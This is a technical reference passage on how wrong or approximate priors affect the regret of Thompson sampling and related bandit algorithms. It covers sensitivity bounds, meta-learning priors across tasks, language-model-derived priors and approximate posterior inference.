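The expression in brackets replaces B. The runs separate with probability at most 2nHε, and in the worst case this happens in exactly the environments where the arms differ most. The expression bounds the average gap between the best and worst arms in those environments. As ε shrinks, those environments become rarer and more extreme, so the average gap grows, but only as the square root of a logarithm. The number of arms now matters because with more arms, one of them is more likely to be extreme.

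The constants in the bound are large. For Thompson sampling with H = 10, ε = 0.01 and six arms that have independent standard normal priors, the bound is about 39. The best and worst arms differ by about 2.5 on average, so no agent can lose more than about 25 in expectation over the 10 decisions. The bound falls below 25 only when ε is below about 0.006.

### A problem in which the loss grows like H²

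Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem in which k-shot Thompson sampling loses close to kH²εB/2, a quarter of the upper bound, so the square of H is not an artifact of the proof. The construction requires a long run, many more arms than decisions, and an ε much smaller than 1/(kH).

In this problem, one of many ordinary arms gives a reward of almost 1, and the others give almost nothing. The ordinary arms all look alike at the start. A special arm gives a reward of exactly 1 with probability ε. Otherwise its reward is tiny, and the exact size encodes which ordinary arm is the good one. Rewards have no noise, so after trying the special arm once, the agent knows which arm to choose for the rest of the run.

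The wrong prior differs from the right one only in ruling out a reward of 1 from the special arm. An agent with this prior never draws an environment in which the special arm is best, so it never tries that arm. It keeps guessing among the ordinary arms and almost never finds the good one. With the right prior, the agent has a probability of about kε at each decision of drawing an environment in which the special arm gives a reward of 1. It then tries the special arm, usually gets a reward close to 0, and learns from that reward which ordinary arm is good.

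For H = 100, ε = 0.001 and k = 1, the agent with the right prior tries the special arm in about 9.5% of runs, on average near the middle of the run. Over all runs, it earns on average about 4.8 more than the agent with the wrong prior. The upper bound on this difference is 20.

Almost all of this loss comes from missed information, since the special arm's own reward is only about 0.001 per try. Thompson sampling with the right prior finds the information by accident, when it tries the special arm on the remote chance that it is the best. Even then it earns only about 5, while an agent that knew the good arm would earn almost 100. A rule that accounts for the value of information would try the special arm first under either prior. For example, the exact version of the look-ahead rule 2-RHC with w = 0.5 gives the special arm an initial score of about 0.5 and every ordinary arm a score near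 0. It would earn about 99 with either prior, but the cap n is far larger for its sampled version than for Thompson sampling.

### Needless tries and missed ones

Simchowitz and colleagues use their two-arm problem, in which arm 1 pays 0.5 on average, to show that the probability of separation can grow with H. The right prior assigns probability 1 to arm 2 paying nothing, while the wrong prior assigns probability ε to arm 2 paying 1. Results from arm 1 give no information about arm 2, so the agent with the wrong prior has the same chance of trying arm 2 at every decision until it first does so. It tries arm 2 at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(kH), which is at least kHε/2 as long as ε is at most 1/(2kH). The proof's upper bound on this probability, 2kHε, is therefore at most four times too high here.

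The expected loss in this problem is tiny, however. The first try of arm 2 yields nothing, which rules out a mean of 1, and the agent returns to arm 1 for good. For H = 100, ε = 0.001 and k = 1, the agent tries arm 2 with probability 0.095 and loses 0.5 when it does, an expected loss of 0.048. Failing to explore can be worse than exploring needlessly, because it can reduce the reward at every later decision instead of only on the exploratory tries.

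Suppose the two priors trade places, so that arm 2 has a mean of 1 in one environment out of a thousand and the wrong prior excludes this. The agent with the wrong prior then does better over a short run. Over 100 decisions, the agent with the right prior loses about 0.048 in expected reward by trying arm 2 and gains only 0.002 from finding a good arm 2, so the agent with the wrong prior gets about 0.045 more. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected loss from trying arm 2 is still only about 0.5, but the expected gain is 4.5, so the agent with the right prior is ahead by 4. The theorem limits the difference whichever agent is ahead.

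### Priors that give the truth little weight

An earlier paper, *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015), fixes the true model and varies its prior probability, p. It considers problems with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. Liu and Li proved that Thompson sampling's worst-case regret is of order √(H/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)·H) when p is close to 1. The upper bounds assume that no single reward can be much more probable under one model than under the other, so the agent has to accumulate evidence. The special arm violates this assumption because it reveals everything in one try.

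In Liu and Li's hard problem for a poor prior, arm 2 has an average reward of 0.5 in both models. Arm 1's average reward is slightly higher than that in the true model and slightly lower in the false one. The agent can therefore learn which model is true only by taking arm 1, which it does with the probability it currently gives to the true model. If the prior probability p of the true model is 0.01, the agent starts by trying arm 1 about once in a hundred decisions. Liu and Li set the difference between the arms to 1/√(8pH), where H is the number of decisions. For this p and 10,000 decisions, the difference is 0.035. Evidence accumulates slowly when the difference is this small, but the lost reward still adds up to order √(H/p). If p falls from 0.5 to 0.005, this worst-case loss grows tenfold.

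The problem for a good prior reverses the roles, so the agent now occasionally chooses a slightly worse arm. For H = 1,000 and p = 0.99, the arms differ by 0.11. The regret is at least 0.22 by Liu and Li's lower bound, and at most 1.1, because the chance of a wrong choice never exceeds 1 − p. The H² theorem also applies to this case if P is certain of the true model. Then ε = 1 − p = 0.01, and the agent with prior P has no regret. The theorem's bound is over 2,000, although the agent would lose at most 112 even if it chose the worse arm every time.

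The proofs of the upper bounds depend on a property of Bayes' rule. In the true environment, the expected value of one divided by the true model's posterior probability stays constant over time, whatever actions the agent takes. The true model's probability therefore has at most a one in ten chance of falling to a tenth of its starting value. Since unlucky observations rarely lead the agent to dismiss the true model, the main danger is a prior that gives that model very little probability.

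*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, a 2026 paper, gives a lower bound on the regret that an agent incurs before it identifies the best arm, if its prior is confident in a wrong one. The bound grows only logarithmically as the prior's weight on the other arms shrinks. With two arms, a gap parameter of 0.1 and a permitted error of 5%, the bound is 9.5 when the best arm has a prior probability of 0.01, and 14.9 when it has 0.0001. This bound is only loosely comparable with √(H/p), because that result lets the gap between the arms vary with H and p, while this one holds the gap fixed.

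### Why a grain of truth is enough only in the long run

A common argument for not worrying about the prior is that it needs only a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability for the true environment. Enough data will then correct the rest. Liu and Li express the argument as a formula. A true environment with prior weight p contributes p times its own regret to the Bayesian regret, and no other environment contributes less than zero. Therefore

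regret in the true environment ≤ Bayesian regret / p.

Russo and Van Roy showed that Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret under its own prior is at most √(½·K·S·H), where S is the entropy of the best arm's identity. After dividing by p, the bound still grows like √H, so the loss per decision goes to zero as H increases.

Dividing by p makes the guarantee slow to take effect. With two arms, two models and p = 0.01, the bound is about 24·√H. For the news site's ten recommendations it is 75, although the site can lose at most 10. The bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only after about 560 decisions, and it guarantees an average loss below 0.01 only after 5.6 million.

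The same reasoning extends to continuous priors, which give every individual environment probability zero. If P's density is at most C times Q's everywhere, the regret of the agent with prior Q, averaged over P, is at most C times its Bayesian regret under Q. Suppose a clinic uses flat priors for two treatments when the correct prior for each is Beta(2,1). The density ratio is at most 2 for each treatment and 4 for the pair, so the clinic's regret over 1,000 patients is at most 4 × 26, or about 105. The priors are at least 0.25 apart in total variation distance, so the H² bound is at least 500,000. For long runs with a broad prior, the grain-of-truth argument is far more useful.

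The usual long-run guarantees are compatible with the worst-case results for wrong priors. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) explains that the guarantees fix a problem and let the number of decisions, H, grow, whereas the worst-case results allow the hardest problem to change with H. In Liu and Li's setting, worst-case regret of order √(H/p) becomes linear in H when the prior weight p is 1/H. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) adds that the standard guarantees for fixed environments rely on diffuse priors, which ensure that the agent tries every arm often enough.

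### Comparing the agent with the best arm

Comparing the rule with the best arm, instead of with the same rule under the right prior, gives a bound in which the error in the prior adds only a term proportional to H.

Take the agent with prior Q and imagine it in environments drawn from Q. Its prior is then correct, so with rewards between 0 and 1 its Bayesian regret is at most √(½·K·S·H). Now draw the environments from P instead. The agent's regret in any one environment lies between 0 and HB, so its average changes by at most ε·HB. Therefore

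regret of the agent with prior Q, averaged over P ≤ √(½·K·S·H) + εHB.

For two arms, H = 100, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, this gives at most 8.3 + 1 = 9.3. The agent with the right prior cannot outperform the best arm, so its advantage over the agent with the wrong prior is also at most 9.3. The bound from the H² theorem is 200 here, which is no restriction.

The lower bound holds because it uses many more arms than decisions. With 10,000 arms and 100 decisions, √(½·K·S·H) can exceed 2,000, so the bound against the best arm is useless. The H² bound still limits how much the wrong prior adds to an already large regret. A news site with thousands of articles and ten recommendations also has many more arms than decisions, but it is unlikely to have an article that reveals which other article the reader would like best.

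*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* proves a similar result with KL divergence. If the K arms are independent and have the same prior, the wrong prior adds at most √(½·K·KL(right prior, wrong prior)) to the regret per decision, where the KL divergence is between the two priors for a single arm. This term does not depend on H, and the paper gives an example in which the loss per decision stays constant however long the run. This happens because an agent seldom tries an arm that is very unlikely to be the best under its prior, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake.

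### Normal priors and noisy rewards

For some families of priors, a small error costs much less than the worst case. Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2021), in *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, studied linear bandits, in which d unknown numbers describe the environment and an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The unknown numbers have a normal prior and the rewards have normal noise. The agent spends its first τ decisions on random actions and then follows its usual rule, for instance Thompson sampling. If the assumed prior is close enough to the right one, and at least as wide, then up to logarithmic factors

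regret with the assumed prior ≤ (1 + c) · (regret with the right prior) + a term of order τ.

The constant c grows with the sum of the error in the prior's mean and τ times the error in its covariance matrix, which describes the prior's spread and correlations. The error multiplies the ordinary regret by a constant, so total regret for Thompson sampling still grows like √H.

The H² argument counts a chance for the two agents to separate at every decision, whereas the proof counts it only once, at the beginning. Agents with slightly different priors can end the exploration phase with identical posteriors if they see slightly different rewards, and noise makes those rewards almost equally probable. Suppose both agents assume a normal prior with variance 1 for an arm, but one centers it at 0 and the other at 0.1. After ten tries with a noise variance of 1, a difference of 0.1 in the total reward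 exactly cancels the difference in the priors. The noise in that total has a standard deviation of 3.2, which is large enough that the two agents' rewards can be coupled to make their beliefs about this arm coincide with probability 0.987. Once their beliefs about every arm coincide, the agents behave identically for the rest of the run, however long it is. The priors themselves are 0.04 apart, which would make the H² bound uninformative after 12 decisions.

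Peleg and colleagues point out that the H² lower bound requires far more arms than decisions and does not apply to their setting. The bound also relies on noiseless rewards, which let one observation reveal the best arm, and on a prior that Simchowitz and colleagues themselves call contrived. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) avoids the H² factor differently, for normal priors, by having the agent learn the prior's unknown mean as well. Over m tasks of H decisions each, uncertainty about the mean adds regret of order √(d·m·H) + d·m, up to logarithmic factors.

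The exploration phase that Peleg and colleagues require can be longer than a very short run. To learn about all d unknown numbers, the agent needs at least d random actions. If a site describes each reader with 50 numbers and can make only ten recommendations, the reader leaves before the exploration phase is over.

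## A prior estimated from earlier tasks

The news site with only ten recommendations per reader can still learn from all its readers what readers in general are like. Call one run of H decisions in one environment, such as one reader's visit, a task, and suppose that the environments of all tasks come independently from the same unknown prior P. The agent can explore in the first tasks, estimate P from the results, and use the estimate as its prior from then on. Researchers call this meta-learning. Simchowitz and colleagues analyze a version in which the agent fixes its estimate after m₀ exploratory tasks. (Numbers in this section without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

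### Estimating Beta and normal priors

Suppose a treatment's cure rate varies from hospital to hospital according to an unknown Beta(α, β) distribution, and each hospital gives the treatment to two patients. The share p₁ of all patients who recover estimates the mean, α/(α+β), but many Beta distributions have the same mean. The share p₂ of hospitals where both patients recover shows how much the cure rate varies. If it were 2/3 everywhere, both patients would recover in 44% of hospitals. Under Beta(2,1), which also has a mean of 2/3, they both recover in 50%. Solving for the parameters gives

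α + β = (p₁ − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁²), and α = p₁·(α + β).

This is the method of moments, which picks the parameters whose predicted averages match the observed ones. It needs at least two tries of an arm within the same task, because single tries give information only about the mean. It can also need many tasks, because a small error in p₂ can change the estimates considerably. If p₂ is estimated as 0.49 instead of 0.50, the estimate of α + β rises from 3 to 3.9.

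Simchowitz and colleagues use the same method for K independent arms, giving each arm an equal share of the exploratory tasks. They prove that the estimated prior is within a total variation distance of ε of P, with probability at least 1 − f, if

m₀ ≥ C·K²·log(K/f)/ε²,

where C depends only on the true Beta parameters. One factor of K arises because the arms share the tasks, so each arm's error shrinks only like √(K/m₀). The other arises because the errors of K arms add up to about √K times the error of one.

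With a normal prior, which can also include correlations between arms, the agent makes its first two choices in each task uniformly at random. The average reward of an arm estimates its prior mean. To estimate the covariance of arms a and b, the agent multiplies the two rewards in the tasks where it happened to choose a and b, averages these products, and subtracts the product of the two means. The noise in the two rewards is independent, so it cancels on average. The number of tasks that suffices is now

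m₀ ≥ C·(K⁴ + K³·log(1/f))/ε².

The fourth power of K comes from estimating the covariance matrix, and it falls to K² if the agent already knows that matrix. The constant C can be large when arms are strongly correlated, because a small error in the covariance then matters more. In the proof, the covariance part grows with (σ⁴ + v²)/λ², where σ² is the noise variance, v is the largest prior variance of any arm, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. This ratio is 2 for six uncorrelated arms with σ² = v = 1, and 200 for the six correlated arms in the simulation below.

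### How many tasks a fixed loss requires

The bound from the previous section, 2nH²εB, turns these distances into lost reward. To keep the loss per task below L, the agent needs ε ≤ L/(2nH²B). Putting this into the result for Beta priors gives the following derivation, which is this reference's own:

m₀ ≥ 4·C·K²·log(K/f)·n²·H⁴·B²/L².

The sufficient number of tasks therefore grows as the fourth power of H. For Thompson sampling with two arms, H = 10, B = 1 and L = 0.5, the required ε is 0.0025, and K²/ε² is 640,000 before including the constant and the logarithm. With H = 20, K²/ε² rises to 10.2 million. A rule that combines 11 samples needs 121 times as many tasks as Thompson sampling. If the agent can accept a fixed loss per decision instead of per task, the number of tasks grows only as H².

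These are upper bounds on what the agent needs, and they are pessimistic because the H² theorem is. If we compare the agent with the best arm instead, a wrong prior adds at most εHB, so ε can be 0.05 in the same example and K²/ε² is only 1,600. But that comparison also includes the regret that Thompson sampling can have even with the right prior, which is up to 2.6 per task.

Exploration has a cost too. If the prior error after m₀ tasks is c/√m₀, and an exploratory task can lose up to HB, then m further tasks bring the total extra loss to at most

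m₀·HB + m·2nH²B·c/√m₀.

The best choice of m₀ is (c·n·H·m)^(2/3), so this bound on the total extra loss grows as m^(2/3).

### Sampling the prior as well

The agent can avoid a separate exploration phase by treating the prior as unknown. In *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues, 2021), the agent starts with a probability distribution over possible priors. At the start of each task it draws one prior from this distribution, runs Thompson sampling with it for the whole task, and then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. One of the paper's examples has two candidate priors. Under the first, arm 1's success rate follows Beta(6,2) and arm 2's follows Beta(2,6), and the second prior swaps these distributions. If both priors are equally likely at the start, a single success with arm 1 raises the probability of the first to 0.75.

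When the rewards and the prior are normal, a task in which the agent tries an arm N times adds N/(N·v + σ²) to the precision (one divided by the variance) of the agent's belief about that arm's prior mean. This never exceeds 1/v, because each task supplies only one draw from the prior. With v = σ² = 1, one try adds 0.5, ten tries add 0.91, and the limit is 1, so more tries within a task are a poor substitute for more tasks.

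For normal priors with a known spread, Kveton and colleagues bound total regret over m tasks by the regret of Thompson sampling with the right prior, plus a term of order K·H²·√m for learning the prior. The H² arises for the same reason as in the theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues. The √m comes from summing errors in the prior mean, which shrink like 1/√s after s tasks. The analysis also requires the agent to try each arm once at the end of every task, so that every arm has some data, and this adds a term of order K·m. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their sensitivity bound is smaller by a factor of at least √K in this setting.

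In 2021, Kveton and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 20 tasks of 200 decisions each, averaged over 100 runs. It beat Thompson sampling with a prior that ignored what the tasks had in common, and after a few tasks it lost reward almost as slowly as Thompson sampling with the right prior. In their two-arm normal problem, K·H²·√m is about 358,000 even without its constants, while an agent that always took the worse arm would lose only about 2,300 on average. The advantage shrank when environments drawn from the same prior varied almost as much as the candidate priors differed from each other, since knowing the prior then does little to help predict the next task.

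### Learning means and correlations

Simchowitz and colleagues ran three simulations in 2021, each with 100 repetitions. The first had six arms and H = 10. The prior means were 0.5, 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, every prior variance was 1, and the reward noise also had a variance of 1. The arms formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each group and none between groups. Four versions of Thompson sampling faced 10,000 tasks:

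- one with the right prior;
- one with a wrong prior, in which all means were 0 and the arms were independent;
- one that learned the means but kept assuming independent arms with a variance of 1;
- one that learned the means and the covariance matrix.

Both learners soon earned more reward than the agent with the wrong prior. After 5,000 exploratory tasks, the one that learned the covariance earned nearly as much as the agent with the right prior, not counting the reward it lost while exploring. The one that learned only the means leveled off much lower. If the first reward from arm 1 is 1 higher than expected, an agent with the right prior raises its estimate for arm 1 by 0.5 and its estimates for the two related arms by 0.45 each. An agent that assumes independence updates only its estimate for arm 1, and with ten decisions per task it has little time to learn about the related arms separately.

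Even when the means are known exactly, the independent prior is 0.88 from the right one in total variation distance, so more tasks cannot bring this learner close to P. The theorem on normal priors requires far more tasks than the full learner needed. For six arms and ε = 0.05, K⁴/ε² is about 518,000 before multiplying by the constant. The learning curves somewhat overstate both learners' performance, because Simchowitz and colleagues plot the best-performing number of exploratory tasks at each point in time.

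The second simulation was a contextual problem, in which the agent sees the features of each action before it chooses. There were six actions, each with six random features that changed at every decision. An action's mean reward was a weighted sum of its features, and the agent had H = 20 decisions to learn the six weights. The right prior centered every weight at 1 with a variance of 0.1, while the wrong prior centered them at 0 with a variance of 1. The learner estimated the weights in each exploratory task by least squares and formed a prior from those estimates. It quickly overtook the agent with the wrong prior and eventually matched the agent with the right one.

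### Arms that reveal the task

The third simulation shows the limits of Thompson sampling even when it has the right prior. There were 20 arms, 16 possible environments with noiseless rewards, and H = 10. Sixteen of the arms were each the best arm in a different environment. The other four always gave low rewards, but those rewards could reveal which environment the agent was in. Four environments had a probability of 9/40 each and the other twelve had 1/120 each, so one of the four informative arms was almost always enough to identify the environment. The wrong prior made all 16 environments equally likely.

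Thompson sampling never tried the informative arms, because they were not the best arm in any environment. It began with one of the four arms that were probably best when it had the right prior, and with any of the 16 when it had the wrong one. The look-ahead rule 2-RHC, which scored each arm by how much its result would improve the next choice (w = 1), began with an informative arm under either prior. With the right prior, it nearly always chose the most useful informative arm and earned much more than any version of Thompson sampling. With the wrong prior, it chose among the four informative arms at random. A version that learned the prior from at most 200 exploratory tasks was soon competitive with the version given the right prior.

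The right and wrong priors are 4·(9/40 − 1/16) = 0.65 apart. The look-ahead rule's constant is n = 4,600, so the bound on its loss is 2·4,600·100·0.65·B, or about 598,000·B. Thompson sampling's constant is 1, which gives a bound of 130·B. No agent can lose more than 10·B in ten decisions. Both bounds exceed this maximum, so they don't help predict the rewards in this problem, where the look-ahead rule earned more than Thompson sampling despite its far larger constant.

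The layout suggests that each informative arm separates only four of the 16 environments. If so, an agent that tries these arms in random order needs 2.5 tries on average to identify the environment, and one that starts with the right arm needs 1.2. The wrong prior then makes the look-ahead rule waste little more than one decision in ten. But the theorem becomes informative for this rule only when ε is below about 0.00001. Even if every exploratory task revealed its environment, estimating the 16 probabilities that accurately would take about ten billion tasks.

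### Priors learned from other users

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies the same idea to personalizing a language-model tutor that can answer in six teaching styles. Each student asks 24 questions, sees two answers to each and picks one. The method starts with no data and learns a mixture prior, which combines several typical preference profiles, from earlier students' sessions. Compared with showing random pairs of answers, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret on new students and topics, counting the losses on the first students too. That is a little over half of what a simple model fitted to each student in hindsight achieved. Language models played the students, so the result depends on how well they imitate human preferences.

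*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the approach to environments with states. Its method learns the mean and covariance of a normal prior across tasks, then widens the learned prior to protect the agent from estimation errors.

### Priors taken from a language model

When a new product has no earlier tasks from which to estimate a prior, a language model may be able to supply one. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Korean comics platform that uses readers' comments to advertise its titles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored how likely each comment was to attract clicks. Thompson sampling treated a score μ as 40 imaginary showings of the comment, with a fraction μ of them clicked, which makes the prior roughly Beta(1 + 40μ, 1 + 40(1 − μ)). One version adjusted the score for the reader's gender, and another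 favored comments that described what was distinctive about a title. Each version ran for four weeks with about 595,000 users, as did a version with flat priors.

Overall, the gender version raised the click rate by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, and the content version lowered it by 5.7%. Among comments with 10 to 49 earlier showings, the gender version raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content version raised it by 7.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall one because each version influenced which comments reached 10 showings.

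The scores were far too high as click probabilities. The instructions to GPT-4.1 placed typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, but users clicked on only 1.8% of the comments they saw. With μ = 0.2, a comment that gets one click in 40 showings still has a posterior mean of 0.12, compared with 0.05 under a flat prior. But an error shared by all comments matters less than one that puts them in the wrong order. Under flat priors, comments with higher gender-adjusted scores attracted more clicks, while the content scores had no clear relationship with clicks.

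The number of imaginary observations determines how long a wrong prior lasts. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Jump Start or False Start?* by deliberately corrupting a language model's answers. Their agent used an upper confidence bound rather than posterior sampling, but it too could start with a wrong belief. GPT-4o answered questions about which of two vaccines a person would choose, and the agent trained on these answers before it was given real survey responses. The table shows how much this training reduced regret, compared with no such training, for each share of answers reversed.

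| Answers reversed | 1,000 synthetic answers | 10,000 synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

Adding more synthetic answers improved results when most were right and worsened them when most were wrong. Replacing answers with random ones never made the agent clearly worse than one that started from nothing. Real mismatches may do harm even without added errors. On a survey about travel destinations, 10,000 answers from the model Qwen 3 raised average regret by 2.5%, but the margin of error was as large as the effect.

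Bayley and colleagues attribute these results to the error in the agent's starting estimate, weighted by how much synthetic data supports that estimate in each direction. In each of their three surveys, the language models with smaller weighted error also reduced regret more. Calculating this error requires the real responses, so a designer without them cannot use it to decide whether to trust a prior.

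An earlier paper, *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (2024), introduced this kind of training and reported that it reduced early regret by 14% to 20%. *LLM-PriorCB* turns a language model's reward estimates into a separate prior for each action, and reports lower regret than the earlier method on film recommendations and on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The wording of the problem can distort such estimates. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that the names of the actions affect how language models explore when the models choose the actions themselves.

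*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a study of digital health coaching, found that data generated by a language model were useful when no real data existed, but that 40 to 200 real samples per action clearly outperformed any number of generated ones.

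## A posterior computed only approximately

Updating a Beta prior takes one addition per patient, but most models have no such shortcut. If a cure rate depends on a patient's age, weight and medical history through a neural network, a clinic cannot compute its exact posterior and has to draw from an approximation. Even with the right prior and the right likelihood, it then samples from the wrong distribution, and it does so again at every decision. (Numbers below without a named source are this reference's own arithmetic.)

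### Why a repeated error can outlast the data

Suppose a treatment cures 60% of patients, and a clinic starts with a Beta(11,1) prior on the cure rate, as if it had already seen ten cures, although the right prior is Beta(1,1). After ten patients, six of them cured, its posterior mean is 0.77 instead of 0.58. Because the error was introduced only once, in the prior, its effect shrinks as data accumulate, and after 1,000 patients, 600 of them cured, the posterior mean is 0.604 instead of 0.600.

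Now suppose the prior is right, but the clinic's software overstates this treatment's cure rate by 0.02 in every draw. After 1,000 patients the error is still 0.02. If a second treatment cures 61% and the software draws its cure rate correctly, the clinic will end up mostly choosing the worse treatment, however many patients it sees.

A wrong prior can also have lasting effects if it keeps the agent from trying an arm. But exact updating limits the resulting error in the agent's beliefs. If two priors are ε apart, their posteriors are on average at most 2ε apart at every decision. Approximate updating has no such limit unless the method guarantees one.

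Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, proved a bound that shows how repeated errors add up. It covers linear bandits with normal priors and normal noise, and it holds for any rule:

The Bayesian regret over H decisions is at most c₁·√(d·S·H) plus c₂ times the sum, over those decisions, of the distance between the rule's action probabilities and the posterior probabilities that each action is best.

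Here d is the number of unknown weights, S is the entropy of the best action's identity, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the prior and the noise. The distance is the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. It is zero for exact Thompson sampling, which leaves only the first term. If the distance stays at 0.05, its sum over 10,000 decisions is 500 and grows in proportion to H. If the distance is 1/√t at decision t, the sum is about 200 and grows like √H, as the first term does.

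### The α-divergence

Inference methods differ in which errors they try to avoid. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, compare them with a family of measures called α-divergences. If P is the exact posterior and Q the approximation, then

D_α(P, Q) = (1 − ∫ P(x)^α · Q(x)^(1−α) dx) / (α·(1 − α)).

At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limits are the two KL divergences. The table applies it to a choice between two arms. In the "omits" column, the exact posterior gives arm 1 a 0.1 probability of being best, and the approximation gives it zero. In the "adds" column, the exact posterior gives it zero and the approximation gives it 0.1.

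| α | D_α(P, Q) | Method that tries to minimize it | Approximation omits arm 1 | Approximation adds arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | KL(Q, P) | Variational inference | 0.105 | infinite |
| 0.5 | Twice the squared Hellinger distance | – | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 1 | KL(P, Q) | Expectation propagation | infinite | 0.105 |
| 2 | Half the χ² divergence | χ² variational inference | infinite | 0.056 |

Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions, such as normal ones, for the member with the smallest divergence from the posterior at α = 0. This divergence heavily penalizes placing probability where the posterior has little, but only lightly penalizes missing some of the posterior, so the result tends to fit the main peak and ignore smaller ones. Expectation propagation, which fits simple distributions piece by piece, aims to minimize the divergence at α = 1, where the best fit covers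 the whole posterior and some regions where the posterior has little probability. Markov chain Monte Carlo generates draws by a random walk whose distribution converges to the posterior if it runs long enough. Its error is usually stated in total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds using the KL divergence in either direction.

### Draws that are too wide or too narrow

In a 2019 paper, Phan and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed, with means of 0.6 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent's prior ranks the arms in the wrong order, with means of 0.1 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation multiplies the standard deviation of the exact posterior by 4.5, and another multiplies it by 0.3. The first keeps KL(P, Q) at about 2 and the second keeps KL(Q, P) at about 1.5, however narrow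 the posterior becomes. Over 1,000 simulated runs of 100 steps each, both approximations had higher average regret than exact sampling.

With the wide draws, the agent explores too much. Suppose it has tried each arm 50 times and seen averages equal to the true means. Under exact Thompson sampling it would choose arm 2 less than 1% of the time, but with the wide draws it still chooses arm 2 29% of the time, even though it has enough data to tell that arm 1 is very likely better.

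With narrow draws, the agent explores too little. It begins with arm 2 in almost every run and soon learns that its mean is about 0.5, while its belief about arm 1 is still centered at 0.1. An exact draw for arm 1 exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.21, so an agent using exact draws soon tries the arm and corrects its mistaken belief. A narrow draw exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.004, and at that rate about two runs in three would finish all 100 steps without trying arm 1.

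A hundred steps are too few to show whether regret is linear. It is not linear for the wide draws, which lead to the choice of arm 2 less than 1% of the time after 1,000 tries of each arm. Phan and colleagues' theorems apply only to approximations that do more harm than a constant change of width.

### Too much exploration within any error budget

Suppose there are two arms, arm 1 is truly better, and the prior gives arm 2 some chance of being better. Phan and colleagues prove that for any α above 0, and however small the cap η on the α-divergence, some approximation stays within the cap at every decision and has linear regret.

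The approximation divides the posterior density by a number r > 1 wherever arm 1 is better and scales up the density everywhere else so that the total is one. It then picks arm 1 with probability at most 1/r. At α = 1, the divergence is at most ln r, so a budget of η allows r = e^η, and the agent loses at least (1 − e^(−η)) times the gap between the arms at every decision. With η = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the loss is at least 0.0095 per decision, however long the agent runs.

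Suppose the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better has fallen to 0.001. With η = 0.1, the approximation may raise this almost a hundredfold, to 0.096. The change has little effect on KL(P, Q) because KL(P, Q) weights each region by its exact probability, which is almost zero where arm 2 is better.

More data cannot help, because the exact posterior already favors the right arm and the approximation moves probability away from it each time. Regret still grows linearly if the agent uses such an approximation for only a tenth of its decisions and chooses perfectly for the rest.

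### Too little exploration within a budget

For α below 1, the second theorem gives the opposite failure. The approximation assigns zero density wherever arm 1 is better and rescales the rest, so the agent always takes arm 2. If z is the exact posterior probability that arm 2 is better, KL(Q, P) is ln(1/z), which is 0.105 for z = 0.9 and 0.69 for z = 0.5.

This divergence would grow if the agent learned that arm 1 is better, so the theorem needs a prior under which arm 2's results carry no information about the difference between the arms. For example, treatment 2 could be a standard drug, and treatment 1 the same drug plus a supplement whose added effect is independent of how well the drug works. A clinic that gives everyone the standard drug learns nothing about the supplement. Then z never changes, so the approximation stays within the same budget and the agent loses the full gap at each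 decision.

With a small budget, this failure can occur only if the prior already favors the worse arm. For η = 0.1, z must be at least 0.905. The first failure does not require such a prior. For α strictly between 0 and 1, an approximation can fail in either way.

In both constructions, Phan and colleagues use their knowledge of which arm is better to move probability in the harmful direction at every decision. An inference method's errors are not chosen using this knowledge, so they may be harmless or partly cancel. The theorems therefore show that a small divergence does not guarantee low regret, but not that variational inference or expectation propagation has linear regret on any particular problem.

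### Occasional random choices as a repair

If sampling from the approximation explores too little, the agent can also pick some arms at random. In the third theorem, α is at most 0, and at decision t the agent picks an arm uniformly at random with probability p_t and otherwise samples from the approximation. If p_t falls to zero but its sum over all decisions is infinite, as with p_t = 1/t, regret is sublinear for any number of arms and any budget.

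The proof has two steps:

1. The random choices ensure that the agent tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior probability of the best arm goes to 1. This step requires either independent normal priors with normal rewards, or a bounded set of possible means with a prior density that is positive throughout.
2. The approximation has to follow. If it kept giving a worse arm a probability q while the exact probability p went to zero, KL(Q, P) would contain the term q·ln(q/p), which grows without limit and would exceed any budget.

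With p_t = 1/t, the agent makes only about 7 random choices in its first 1,000 decisions and 14 in its first million, so this exploration loses little reward. But the theorem gives no rate, and the second step can be very slow. With η = 2, an approximation may choose the worse of two arms 10% of the time until the exact probability that this arm is better falls below about one in ten billion.

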